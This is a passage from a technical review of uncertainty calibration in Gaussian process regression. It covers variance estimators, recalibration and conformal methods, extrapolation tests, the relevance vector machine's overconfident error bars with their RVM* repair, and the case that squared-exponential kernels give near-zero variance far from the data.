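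Their kernel is s² min(x, x'), that of Brownian motion. Maximum likelihood estimates s² by taking the squared difference between each value and its left neighbour, dividing it by the gap between their inputs, and averaging the results. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each value from all the others, which for this kernel means interpolating between its two neighbours. It then estimates s² by dividing each squared error by the variance predicted with s² = 1 and averaging the results. For a smooth function, interpolation errors shrink faster than the differences between neighbours as the observations get closer together. Maximum likelihood therefore makes the error bars too wide between observations.

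Naslidnyk and colleagues measure a function's smoothness by how many derivatives it has, counted fractionally, so that Brownian motion has smoothness ½. Their results indicate that maximum likelihood can give calibrated error bars for functions with smoothness up to 1, and cross-validation for functions with smoothness up to 3/2. The limit for cross-validation comes from the observations at the ends of the interval, which are harder to predict. Their interior cross-validation method leaves these observations out of the average, which raises the limit to 2.

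These guarantees apply between the observations, and the same estimators can fail badly outside their range. For f(x) = x with 100 equally spaced observations from 0.01 to 1, successive values differ by 0.01, so maximum likelihood gives s² = 0.01²/0.01 = 0.01. Beyond the last observation, the Brownian model predicts the last value, 1, with variance s²(x − 1). At x = 2 the standard deviation is 0.1, but the true value is 2, so the error is ten standard deviations. Cross-validation gives s² = 0.0001 and an error of 100 standard deviations. Interior cross-validation discards the end points, which are the only ones that test a prediction beyond the other data. It gives s² = 0, and therefore no error bar, because interpolation is exact for a straight line.

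For other kernels, Pion and Vazquez summarize two earlier results. Karvonen and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for Matérn-type kernels with only the scale fitted by maximum likelihood, the ratio of the actual error to the stated standard deviation grows at most like √n for functions that suit the kernel, so the model can become overconfident, but only slowly. Hadji and Szabó, in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors* (2019), studied squared-exponential kernels whose length-scale is chosen by marginal likelihood. For a large class of true functions, the probability that the model's 95% region contains the whole function tends to zero as data accumulate. Enlarging the region can restore coverage if the function meets extra regularity conditions. Karvonen and Oates add that re-estimating the length-scale does not fix the squared-exponential kernel's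 overconfidence away from the data.

### Recalibration

The simplest repair multiplies all the variances by one factor. *The Theory and Practice of Highly Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (2026) multiplies s² and σ² by the same number, which leaves the predicted mean unchanged, and chooses that number by comparing predictions with outputs in a held-out calibration set. Grasselli and colleagues include such a factor in their general formula for error bars in atomistic models and say it must be calibrated on validation data. If the error bars near the data are half as wide as they should be, the factor is 4. This also doubles the standard deviation far from the data, from 1.33 to 2.66, whether or not 1.33 was already correct.

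*Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (2026) lets the factor vary with the input. At each observation, it uses repeated cross-validation to estimate the ratio of the squared error, minus the noise variance, to the predicted variance. The factor at a new input is an average of these ratios, weighted toward closer observations. Far from the data, even the nearest observations are distant, but the factor still comes from them.

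Pion and Vazquez compare several methods that keep the Gaussian process's mean and adjust the intervals using leave-one-out errors. One is full conformal prediction, whose interval includes every value whose error would not be unusual compared with the errors on the existing data. Their own method fits a flexible bell-shaped distribution to the errors and can deliberately choose a wide one. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals, using the more cautious version of their method.

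| Test function | Gaussian process | Full conformal | Fitted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein–Price | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Ackley | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Hartman | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Dixon–Price | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Rosenbrock | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Branin | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The improvement comes with wider intervals. For Goldstein–Price, the fitted distribution's intervals are on average 5.4 times as wide as the original ones, and the conformal intervals are 1.6 times as wide.

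Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage without assuming the kernel is right, but only if the new input comes from the same distribution as the old ones. An input far outside the data violates this condition. Tuning the kernel on the same data also weakens the guarantee. In Lawal and colleagues' benchmark, a conformal version of the Gaussian process covered every test point in one extrapolation task, predicting the strength of old concrete from young specimens. In another, predicting the resistance of yacht hulls at higher speeds, it covered 32% of the test points.

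### Why a random split is the wrong test

The usual coverage test holds out a random fraction of the data, so the training and test inputs come from the same distribution and most test points have training points around them. *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) measured this on eight standard datasets. After the inputs were reduced to the directions that hold 99% of their variation, between 46% and 99.6% of the test points lay inside the convex hull of the training set, the smallest convex region that contains it. The proportion depends on the choice of coordinates, and for a dataset on ship engines it fell to 1.3% when all 14 inputs were used, although those inputs vary almost entirely in two dimensions.

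Pion and Vazquez define calibration relative to the distribution of the inputs, which makes the limitation explicit. A test on one distribution does not establish calibration on another. To test predictions away from the data, we have to hold out a whole region of inputs. Published designs do this in several ways:

- *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) sorts the points along one input and holds out the middle third, which tests a gap with data on both sides.
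- *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models* holds out the top tenth of one input at a time, which tests extrapolation in 61 directions across its datasets.
- *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* ranks the points by distance from the average input, adjusted for the spread of the data, and trains on none of the outermost fifth. Its outputs come from a known function, so it can compare v(x) with the actual error without the noise.

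Lawal and colleagues tested twelve methods on seven engineering datasets at three levels of difficulty. The first level used a random split. The second favoured one end of a physical variable but kept some overlap between training and test data. The third separated training from test conditions, by range in five datasets and by a change of fault type or season in the other two. The Gaussian process's 95% intervals covered 93%, 87% and 70% of the outputs respectively. At the third level, its intervals were among the widest of any method, averaging 56% of the range of outputs.

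Coverage depended strongly on the kernel, which those averages hide. On the ship-engine data, the intervals from a squared-exponential kernel covered every test point but were twice as wide as the range of outputs. Those from a Matérn kernel chosen by validation on the training conditions covered 80%. On the heating data, the same procedure raised coverage from 8% to 48%. (The ship-engine model was a sparse approximation because the training set was large, while the heating model was exact.) Across all the methods with tunable settings, improvement on validation data correlated with improvement at the first two levels, with rank correlations of 0.33 and 0.40. At the third level the correlation was only 0.04, so validation within the training conditions was little guide to which settings would work outside them.

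Widening alone is not enough to pass such a test. *SPARC* (2026), a system for discovering materials, trains a mixture of Gaussian processes on 406 catalysts with low cobalt levels and holds out 56 with higher levels. It reports the ratio of the average standard deviation outside the training range to that inside. This ratio shows whether the error bars widen, but not whether they widen enough. The inside value should also come from held-out points, as it does in one of *SPARC*'s measures, because error bars are narrower at the training points and using them inflates the ratio. Kermode similarly distinguishes ranking from coverage, since error bars can be widest where the errors are largest and still be too narrow there.

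A single held-out region also provides less evidence than its number of test points suggests. If the region is much shorter than a length-scale, the errors in it are nearly identical, so a thousand noise-free test points provide about as much evidence as one. A perfectly calibrated model's 95% intervals would then cover almost all of the points in about 95% of such tests and almost none in the rest. Measuring coverage far from the data therefore requires averaging over many regions or many functions. Every setting, including any recalibration factor, must also be fitted without the held-out outputs. Even then, the result applies to regions like those tested, and the region where the model will be used may lie farther from the data.

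## How much did infinite features improve predictions in the relevance vector machine experiments?

In 2005, Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela compared a finite-feature model, the relevance vector machine, with a Gaussian process on two standard datasets. They also tested a repaired version of the finite model that adds one feature for each prediction. The Gaussian process scored best on both datasets. But its mean predictions were also more accurate, and the test points came from the same distribution as the training points, so the scores only partly measure uncertainty away from the data.

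### A model that deletes most of its features

*Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine* (Tipping, 2001) starts with a constant feature and one feature for each training input, usually a Gaussian bump centred on that input. With n observations, the model has n + 1 weights. Each weight has its own prior precision α_j, and the fitting step sets the precisions and the noise variance by maximizing the marginal likelihood. In practice, many of the precisions grow towards infinity, which fixes their weights at zero, so the algorithm deletes those features. The training inputs whose features remain are called the relevance vectors.

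In *Analysis of Sparse Bayesian Learning*, Faul and Tipping found a closed form for the best value of a single precision when the others are held fixed. Their rule is equivalent to estimating the feature's weight from the data and comparing the estimate ŵ with its standard error r. If |ŵ| is larger than r, the best prior variance for the weight is ŵ² − r². Otherwise the best prior variance is zero, which removes the feature from the model.

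Tipping's relevance vector machine kept six features when fitted to 100 noisy samples of sin(x)/x. The support vector machine, a kernel method that makes predictions without probabilities, used 29. Across five regression benchmarks, the relevance vector machine used on average 15% as many features as the support vector machine, and its errors were 14% lower. These benchmarks did not test its error bars.

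The method is still in use. *Multilevel radial basis function surrogates for noise-robust DSMC-CFD coupling* (2026) fits very noisy gas-flow simulations with a faster version that starts with no features and adds them one at a time. *Joint Model and Data Sparsification via the Marginal Likelihood* (Timans, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to learn the relevance of each observation as well as each feature, because outliers can distort the original.

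### Certainty outside the data and inside it

In an appendix, Tipping points out the problem with the error bars. Far from the training inputs, the bumps fade, as in the five-bump model, so the predicted variance of a new observation falls to the noise variance σ². He concedes that this "may seem odd" but says it is consistent with the prior.

Deleting features makes the overconfidence worse. The data may show only that a weight is hard to distinguish from zero, but an infinite precision fixes that weight at exactly zero, with no uncertainty. The function variance then also shrinks inside the range of the data, wherever the algorithm has removed the nearby bumps. On the Boston house-price data, an average of 27 relevance vectors remained from about 455 training cases.

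### One more feature at the test point

Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela's repair, called RVM∗, leaves the training unchanged. To predict at a new input x, it adds one feature φ∗ centred at x, whose weight w∗ has prior variance 1/α∗. Let g be the vector of the new feature's values at the n training inputs, and let K be the kernel matrix of the trained model. The calculation uses two quantities:

e∗ = φ∗(x) − φ(x)ᵀΣΦᵀg/σ² and s∗ = gᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹g.

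The second term of e∗ is what the trained model would predict at x if we replaced the observed outputs with the values in g. So e∗ is the error at x when we approximate the new feature with the old ones. The quantity s∗ is the precision that the data contribute to the new weight. It is small if the new feature is almost zero at the training inputs, or if the old features can account for its values there.

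Suppose first that we knew w∗. We could subtract w∗g from the outputs, predict with the old features, and add w∗φ∗(x) back. This shifts the old prediction by w∗e∗ and leaves its variance at v(x), because the variance does not depend on the outputs. In fact w∗ is uncertain, with posterior variance 1/(α∗ + s∗). The repaired function variance is therefore

v∗(x) = v(x) + (e∗)²/(α∗ + s∗).

The added term is never negative, because its numerator is a square, α∗ is positive, and s∗ is never negative. The mean also changes, by e∗q∗/(α∗ + s∗), where q∗ = gᵀ(y − Φμ)/σ² measures how well the new feature matches the residuals of the old fit.

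We can apply the repair to the five-bump model, with one observation at each centre and noise variance 0.1. The new bump has width 1 and prior variance 1.

| x | e∗ | s∗ | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 1.00 |

At x = 0, the old features approximate the new bump well, so it adds little variance. At x = 5, they cannot approximate it at all and the data contain almost no information about its weight, so nearly all of the prior variance remains.

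### Why the new prior variance has to be fixed in advance

Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela warn that fitting α∗ like the other precisions would risk deleting the new feature just where the model needs it. The fit removes the feature, making the error bars narrow again, when the estimate of its weight lies within one standard error of zero. If the outputs follow the trained model's predictive distribution, this happens about 68% of the time for an unneeded weight.

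In the remaining cases the fitted prior variance can be unreasonably large. At x = 5 in the example, the standard error of the new weight is 1/√s∗ ≈ 62, so an estimate √2 standard errors from zero would give a prior variance of about 3,900. The data contain almost no information about the function there, so the prior variance has to be assumed. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela set this variance, 1/α∗, to the variance of the observed outputs, and say that other finite values could also be reasonable.

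The repair makes prediction slower. The original model predicts from its M surviving features alone, which takes about M operations for the mean and M² for the variance. RVM∗ also uses all n training points, to estimate the weight of each added feature, and takes about Mn operations for either. Keeping only the outputs at the relevance vectors would save time but make the error bars too wide, because it would leave out other observations near the test point. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela therefore propose RVM∗ as a test of their explanation and do not recommend it for practical use. Adding such a feature at every point, with equal prior variances, would give the squared-exponential process derived earlier.

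In *Sensible Priors for Sparse Bayesian Learning* (2007), Quiñonero Candela, Snelson and Williams later proposed a different fix, which reduces the correlations in the prior. They report that it gives reasonable error bars without losing sparsity. Some Gaussian process approximations also restore missing variance with a correction term.

### The repair also works for features that grow

The unbounded features log(1 + (x − c)²) also failed to give wider error bars away from the data. Each is zero at its own centre, so the new feature, centred at the test point, contributes nothing directly to the function value there. With the repair, the error bars in Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela's illustration still widened as they should.

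The formula for e∗ explains why. Suppose a model has two features centred at −1 and 1, with unit prior variances, and one observation at each centre with noise variance 0.1. A new feature centred at x = 10 has the values 4.8 and 4.4 at the two observations and falls to zero at x = 10. The old features cannot reproduce this fall. When fitted to the values 4.8 and 4.4, they predict about 25 at x = 10, so e∗ is about −25. The data constrain the new weight, with s∗ ≈ 16, but if its prior variance is 1, the new feature still adds about 38 to the predictive variance. The standard deviation at x = 10 rises from 1.3 to 6.3. For a prediction at x = 1, the new feature is centred there and duplicates an old one, so e∗ is zero and the standard deviation stays at 0.31.

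### The two experiments

The first dataset was the Boston house prices, with 13 input variables. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela used ten-fold cross-validation, training on 455 or 456 cases and testing on the remaining 50 or 51. The second dataset was KIN40K, which describes the motion of a robot arm and has eight input variables. For this one they used ten pairs of training and test sets, with 2,000 cases in each set. All three models had a separate length-scale for each input variable, fitted by marginal likelihood, and the Gaussian process had a squared-exponential kernel.

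The experiments measured squared error, absolute error and negative log density, and lower values are better for all three. Negative log density is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the model assigned to the actual output. It penalizes inaccurate means as well as error bars that are too narrow or too wide.

| Dataset | Model | Squared error | Negative log density |
|---|---|---|---|
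| Boston | Relevance vector machine | 0.138 | 0.469 |
| Boston | RVM∗ | 0.135 | 0.408 |
| Boston | Gaussian process | 0.092 | 0.219 |
| KIN40K | Relevance vector machine | 0.0043 | −1.216 |
| KIN40K | RVM∗ | 0.0040 | −1.330 |
| KIN40K | Gaussian process | 0.0024 | −1.745 |

The repair closed 24% of the gap in log density between the relevance vector machine and the Gaussian process on Boston, and 21% on KIN40K. All the differences in log density were statistically significant (p < 0.01), although the overlapping training sets weaken the test somewhat for Boston. The repair hardly changed the squared error on Boston, and the difference was not significant. On KIN40K the squared error improved significantly, which Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela take as a sign that the original model had deleted too many features and was underfitting.

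### How much of the gain came from the error bars?

A model with more accurate means gets a better log density even if its error bars are no more informative. To separate the two effects, we can compute the score each model would get if it kept its own means but used the same error bar at every test point. The constant variance that scores best on the test points is the mean squared error E, which gives an average negative log density of ½ log(2πE) + ½.

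| Dataset | Model | Actual score | Score with the best constant error bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Relevance vector machine | 0.469 | 0.429 |
| Boston | RVM∗ | 0.408 | 0.418 |
| Boston | Gaussian process | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| KIN40K | Relevance vector machine | −1.216 | −1.306 |
| KIN40K | RVM∗ | −1.330 | −1.342 |
| KIN40K | Gaussian process | −1.745 | −1.597 |

The relevance vector machine's error bars were worse than a constant error bar on both datasets. RVM∗'s error bars did about as well as the constant on both, so most of its gain over the original model came from better error bars. On Boston, the Gaussian process led RVM∗ by 0.189, and better mean predictions alone would account for 0.192. On KIN40K, it led by 0.415, of which better mean predictions account for about 0.255. Its error bars also beat the constant by about 0.15 there, so they carried useful information about which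 predictions were less certain.

Even this is little evidence about extrapolation, because neither experiment held out a region of inputs. With eight or 13 input variables, some test points will have been far from any training point, but the averages do not show how well the models predicted them. Noise in the outputs can also hide some of the missing function variance. A test far outside the data could have shown a larger difference between the models, or exposed a poor choice of prior variance in RVM∗ and the Gaussian process.

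The experiments also do not isolate the effect of infinitely many features, because the Gaussian process has a different weight prior from the relevance vector machine and does not delete any features. Martino and Read (2020), in *A Joint introduction to Gaussian Processes and Relevance Vector Machines*, show that a finite model can reproduce the Gaussian process's mean exactly. Its features are the n kernel functions k(x, x_i) centred on the training inputs, and its weights have prior covariance matrix K⁻¹, where K is now the Gaussian process's kernel matrix. The lower squared errors in the experiments therefore did not require infinitely many features.

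The error bars of this finite model are different. Its function variance is smaller than the Gaussian process's by

k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x).

This difference is never negative, because it is the variance the Gaussian process would have if the observations contained no noise. Martino and Read only conjecture this, but it follows from the formula for v(x). The difference is zero at the training inputs and grows to the full prior variance far from them.

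For the kernel √π exp(−(x−x')²/4), with one observation of 2 at x = 0 and noise variance 0.1, the finite model and the Gaussian process both have a standard deviation of 0.31 at the observation. At x = 3, both predict 0.20, but the standard deviation is 0.03 for the finite model and 1.32 for the Gaussian process.

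## Are infinitely many features enough?

After one observation at x = 0, the Gaussian process in the last example had a standard deviation of 1.32 at x = 3. Ten exact observations packed closely around x = 0 would reduce it to 0.17, and twenty would reduce it to 0.0003. The model can therefore be overconfident away from the data, even though it has infinitely many features and the same prior variance everywhere. Karvonen and Oates made this case against the squared-exponential kernel in August 2026, and concluded that nobody should use it as a default.

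These figures assume measurements without noise. Noise weakens the effect considerably, so we add it only later. From here on, the prior variance is 1, so each standard deviation is expressed as a fraction of its prior value.

### Two different limits

The features built from powers of x show where the uncertainty goes. In terms of them, a function drawn from the prior is

f(x) = exp(−x²/(2L²)) Σ_p w_p x^p/(L^p √p!),

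with independent weights of variance 1. As n exact observations close in on x = 0, they determine the function's value and its first n − 1 derivatives there. These n numbers fix the first n weights and contain no information about the others. The variance that remains at a distance d is therefore the part that the other features contribute:

v = exp(−d²/L²) Σ_{p≥n} (d/L)^(2p)/p!.

This is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean (d/L)² is at least n. The table gives the standard deviations.

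| Distance from the cluster | 5 observations | 10 observations | 20 observations | 40 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.06 | 0.0003 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 2L | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 3L | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5L | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.06 |

The standard deviation returns to 1 as the distance from a fixed set of observations grows, but at a fixed distance it falls to zero as observations accumulate in the cluster. The transition occurs at a distance of about L√n, where the Poisson mean equals n, so quadrupling the number of observations doubles that distance.

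The first limit is the familiar return to the prior. The second matters when someone wants a prediction at one place but keeps collecting data elsewhere. The five-bump model's uncertainty also shrank to zero in this second limit, but only at the rate 1/n, because its observations were noisy.

### A bound for any arrangement of observations

The observations do not have to form a tight cluster. Karvonen and Oates prove that if n distinct, noise-free observations lie anywhere in an interval from a to b, then at every point of that interval

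v(x) ≤ 2 (√2(b−a)/L)^(2n)/n!.

If the interval is one length-scale long, the bound is 2 × 2ⁿ/n!. That is about 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ for ten observations and 5 × 10⁻⁸ for fifteen, even if all of them lie in the first tenth of the interval. The true variance can be much smaller. For ten observations clustered at one end, the Poisson formula gives about 10⁻⁷ at the other end. On longer intervals, it takes more observations for the bound to drop below the prior variance. With b − a = 3L it takes 47, but after that the factorial makes the bound shrink faster than any exponential.

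The proof compares the Gaussian process with polynomial interpolation. For exact observations, the posterior standard deviation at x is the largest prediction error at x over all functions of norm 1. The posterior mean is the linear combination of the observed values that minimizes this largest error. The largest error of any other linear rule, such as polynomial interpolation, is therefore an upper bound on the posterior standard deviation.

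One such rule passes a polynomial of degree n − 1 through the n observations. Its error at x is

f⁽ⁿ⁾(ξ)/n! × (x−x₁)(x−x₂)…(x−x_n),

where f⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative and ξ is some point in the interval. Each factor x − x_i is at most b − a in size, wherever the observation lies, which is why the bound does not depend on their positions. For the squared-exponential kernel, the nth derivative of a function of norm 1 is at most L⁻ⁿ√((2n)!/(2ⁿn!)). Squaring the error therefore gives

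v(x) ≤ ((b−a)/L)^(2n) (2n)!/(2ⁿ(n!)³).

Since (2n)!/(n!)² is at most 4ⁿ, the right side is at most (√2(b−a)/L)^(2n)/n!. The theorem's leading factor of 2 comes from a looser estimate of the factorials.

With d input variables, the same argument works if the observations include a grid with m values of each variable, and the bound becomes 2d(√2(b−a)/L)^(2m)/m!. For two variables, each ranging over one length-scale, a ten-by-ten grid gives a bound of 0.001. For ten variables, such a grid has ten billion points, so this version of the theorem is of little practical use in high dimensions. Karvonen and Oates believe that similar bounds hold for almost any set of points but have not proved it.

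Their plots show the two-variable case on the square [−2, 2]², with length-scale 2 and a grid of exact observations in one corner, [1, 2]². With two rougher kernels from the Matérn family, the variance rises quickly outside that corner. With the squared-exponential kernel, the variance is practically zero throughout [0, 1]², which touches the observed square at a single point, and in the rest of the region it is much smaller than with the Matérn kernels. In a second set of plots, with more observations in the same corner, the variance is lower everywhere.

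### Why local values determine the whole function

A function is analytic if its Taylor series around each point converges to the function near that point. Functions drawn from the squared-exponential prior meet a stronger condition, because their Taylor series converge to them on the whole line. The exact values of such a function on any small interval determine it everywhere, since they determine all its derivatives at a point inside the interval, and those derivatives give the Taylor series. By the identity theorem, the values on a small interval also determine any other analytic function on the line.

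Infinite differentiability is not enough for a function's values on one interval to determine its values elsewhere. The function that equals exp(−1/(1−x²)) between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere has derivatives of every order, including at −1 and 1. But the function and all its derivatives are zero to the right of 1, just as they would be if the function were zero everywhere.

The kernel's eigenvalues show how close the model is to a finite one. An eigenfunction φ with eigenvalue λ satisfies

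∫ k(x, x') φ(x) p(x) dx = λ φ(x'),

where p is the density of the inputs. When the eigenfunctions have unit average square, λ_j is the prior variance contributed by the jth one, averaged over the inputs. Rasmussen and Williams give exact eigenvalues for Gaussian-distributed inputs. If the inputs have standard deviation L, the eigenvalues are

λ_j = 0.618 × 0.382^j for j = 0, 1, 2, …

The first ten eigenvalues account for 99.993% of the average prior variance. For rougher processes, the eigenvalues fall only as a power of their index j. If the function has r derivatives and the inputs are uniform, the jth eigenvalue is proportional to j^(−(2r+2)).

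Noisy observations can determine only those eigenfunctions whose eigenvalues are well above σ²/n. With noise variance 0.1, ten of the squared-exponential eigenvalues exceed this level after a thousand observations, and 17 do after a million. For Brownian motion on the interval from 0 to 1, the corresponding numbers are 32 and 1,007. Although both models have infinitely many features, the squared-exponential model behaves much like a regression on about a dozen over this range of inputs.

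*Approximation beats concentration* (2018) shows that, for any input distribution, the eigenvalues of a smooth kernel that depends only on distance decay at a nearly exponential rate, with constants that depend on the kernel and the dimension but not on the data. The eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues contribute little to the prior variance near the data, but they become large farther out and supply the variance there. The model is therefore close to one with finitely many features only within a bounded region.

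### Earlier warnings

Kolmogorov and Wiener studied the prediction of a random process from its past in the 1940s. In his 1999 book on spatial interpolation, which Karvonen and Oates quote, Michael Stein pointed out that under a squared-exponential kernel, observing a process over any short stretch of time would let us predict its entire future perfectly. Stein considered this absurd for physical processes and advised against the kernel. Karvonen and Oates add explicit bounds for finite data sets, since nobody observes a process continuously and without error.

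A second line of work came from optimization. Vazquez and Bect (2009), in *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions*, define the no-empty-ball property, which a process has if the posterior variance at x can tend to zero only when observations come arbitrarily close to x. They prove that a stationary process has the property if its spectral density falls no faster than some power of the frequency, and that the squared-exponential process lacks it.

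The property matters for expected improvement, a popular rule for choosing the next trial in Bayesian optimization. *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement* (2011) recounts a proof by Vazquez and Bect that if a process has the property and the function has a finite norm under the kernel, the trials eventually come arbitrarily close to every candidate. The search therefore finds the optimum. Without the property, this proof fails because the error bar can shrink to zero in a region where no trial has been run.

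Geostatisticians study a related phenomenon called the screening effect, in which observations near x make distant ones irrelevant. Stein (2011), in *When does the screening effect hold?*, identifies a key condition, that the spectral density S changes slowly at high frequencies. For any fixed shift h, the ratio S(ω + h)/S(ω) should approach 1 as ω grows. This holds for every Matérn kernel but not for the squared-exponential kernel, where the ratio is exp(−L²(ωh + h²/2)) and tends to zero for positive h.

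Rough functions can violate the condition too. The kernel max(1 − |x−x'|, 0), which we obtained earlier from overlapping histogram bars, has an oscillating spectral density. In one of Stein's examples, two observations about one unit away reduce the error variance by a quarter, even though a third observation lies extremely close to the prediction point.

### Matérn kernels keep their uncertainty

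The Matérn family has a parameter ν that sets the smoothness. Its functions are k times differentiable (in the mean-square sense) if ν is greater than k, and the spectral density falls as a power of the frequency. Two members have simple formulas, with r = |x−x'|:

- ν = 1/2: k = exp(−r/L)
- ν = 3/2: k = (1 + √3r/L) exp(−√3r/L)

Suppose exact observations fill an entire interval, and we predict at a distance d beyond its end. With ν = 1/2, the last value contains everything the data can tell us, because earlier values add nothing once we know it. The variance is 1 − exp(−2d/L), whether there is one observation or infinitely many. With ν = 3/2, the data also determine the slope at the end of the interval. Conditioning on the value and the slope gives

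v = 1 − exp(−2u)(1 + 2u + 2u²), with u = √3d/L.

Each further step in ν adds one more derivative. The following standard deviations are what remains after infinitely many exact observations.

| Kernel | d = 0.1L | d = L | d = 2L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Matérn, ν = 7/2 | 0.001 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
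| Squared-exponential | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Matérn kernel converges to the squared-exponential kernel as ν goes to infinity, and the table is consistent with this. The distance at which the error bars recover grows roughly as L√(ν/2), so a Matérn kernel with very large ν would be nearly as overconfident as the squared-exponential kernel.

Karvonen and Oates prove a general lower bound. If the nearest observation is at a distance δ of at most 1, then

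v(x) ≥ Cδ^(2ν),

where C depends on the kernel but not on the number of observations, their positions or the noise. The proof uses a function g that equals zero at every observation but not at x. If the true function were g, all the exact observations would be zero, the model would predict zero at x, and its error would be |g(x)|. Since the standard deviation is the largest error over functions of norm 1, it must be at least |g(x)| divided by the norm of g. This works for any kernel whose function space contains functions that are exactly zero outside a small ball around x. Matérn spaces contain them. Spaces of analytic functions cannot, because of the identity theorem. (The Gaussian bumps used as features do not qualify, since they never reach zero.)

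### Infinitely smooth but not analytic

Gevrey kernels avoid this problem even though their functions are infinitely differentiable. Their spectral density is proportional to exp(−ρ|ω|^η) with η between 0 and 1. The functions are not analytic, and the variance at x cannot go to zero unless observations approach x. The lower bound has the form C exp(−cδ^(−κ)), which is much smaller than the Matérn bound for small δ but is positive for any gap. Karvonen and Oates believe that these kernels are new to the Gaussian process literature. Few have a usable formula, the main exception being the case η = 2/3 with one input, which they call the Whittaker kernel.

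*Bumps and polynomials in RKHSs of translation-invariant kernels* (Karvonen, 2021) locates the boundary more precisely, using the integral of g(ω)/(1 + ω²) over all frequencies, where exp(−g(ω)) is the spectral density. If the integral is finite and g is sufficiently regular, then for any ball, however small, the function space contains a nonzero function that is zero outside it. If the integral is infinite, only the zero function in the space can be zero on a whole half-line. For g(ω) = |ω|^η, the integral is finite only when η is below 1. This extends Vazquez and Bect's condition, which covers only spectral densities that fall like a power of ω.

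The inverse quadratic kernel, 1/(1 + r²/L²), is the case η = 1. It is analytic, so its variance also tends to zero everywhere as observations fill an interval, but more slowly. Karvonen and Oates compare it with three other kernels on the interval from 0 to 1, with L = 0.3 and four exact observations in the left half. In the right half, the Whittaker and inverse quadratic kernels give much wider error bars than the squared-exponential kernel.

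### How much protection does noise give?

Even with noisy observations, the squared-exponential variance tends to zero throughout any bounded region if the inputs become dense in some open set, however small. Karvonen and Oates prove this too. Their theorem gives no rate, but the variance formula implies that the decline must be extremely slow.

As before, the n observations reduce the variance at x by at most |k(x)|²/σ². If all of them are at least a distance d away, this is at most n exp(−d²/L²)/σ². At least half the prior variance therefore remains wherever

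d ≥ L√(ln(2n/σ²)).

For a million observations with noise variance 0.1, this distance is 4.1L. Without noise, 26 tightly clustered observations are enough to halve the variance at a distance of 5L, but with noise variance 0.1, halving it there takes at least 3.6 billion observations, however they are arranged. The distance over which the model can be unjustifiably certain grows with the number of observations n like √n when there is no noise, but no faster than √(ln n) when there is.

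Karvonen and Oates accept that the kernel is far less dangerous in regression with noise. Most of their argument concerns interpolation of exact data, such as the output of a deterministic computer simulation. But noise does not make the error bars reliable. *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors* proves a failure of coverage for noisy data and a close relative of the squared-exponential prior. The failure persists even if we enlarge the 95% region by a factor that grows with n, as long as the factor grows more slowly than √(ln n). For a class of analytic functions, a constant factor is enough to ensure coverage.

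### When the effect does not occur

With one input, any n distinct exact observations in an interval are enough for the bound. With two or more inputs, the arrangement matters. Suppose two variables describe each experiment, and the second is zero in all of them, so the observations lie on a line. The kernel is a product of one factor per variable, so even complete knowledge of the function along the line leaves a variance of

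1 − exp(−x₂²/L²)

at a height x₂ above it. One length-scale from the line, the standard deviation is 0.80 after any number of observations.

The variance away from the data also stays above zero when the inputs all lie on a circle, or more generally on any set where some nonzero polynomial equals zero. The function (1 − |x|²/L²) exp(−|x|²/(2L²)) belongs to the kernel's function space, has a squared norm of 5 and vanishes on the circle of radius L. It equals 1 at the centre, so the variance there can never drop below 1/5. Real inputs often lie near such a curve but not exactly on it, and neither theorem then gives the rate at which the uncertainty disappears.

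Karvonen and Oates acknowledge that the kernel has often worked well over the decades, but they object to its use as a default, as in the software packages GPy and scikit-learn. They attribute its popularity partly to convenience. It has a simple formula, its derivatives and many of its integrals are easy to compute, and it is essentially the only kernel that depends on distance alone and also factorizes over the input variables. It can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, which is a common argument for using it, but the Matérn kernels can do this too.

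Tests on real data do not all favour the rougher kernels either. In Lawal and colleagues' engineering benchmark, the squared-exponential kernel had better coverage on the ship-engine data, and the Matérn kernel had better coverage on the heating data. The fitted length-scales and the noise can affect coverage more than the difference in smoothness does.

As with finite models, the narrow error bars are justified if the prior is right, which here requires strong evidence that the response is analytic. Someone who chose the kernel because it was the default has no such evidence.

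### Why re-estimating the length-scale is not a cure

Karvonen and Oates argue that letting the data shorten the length-scale L only slows the collapse, even though a shorter length-scale makes distant values less dependent on each other. In their bound, n! grows roughly like (n/e)ⁿ, so if L² shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the growth of n! and the shrinking of L² nearly cancel. With suitable constants, the variance bound then falls like a power of n, as it would for a Matérn kernel. However, this bound falls over the whole interval, including the parts that contain no observations, whereas a Matérn variance falls only where observations become dense.

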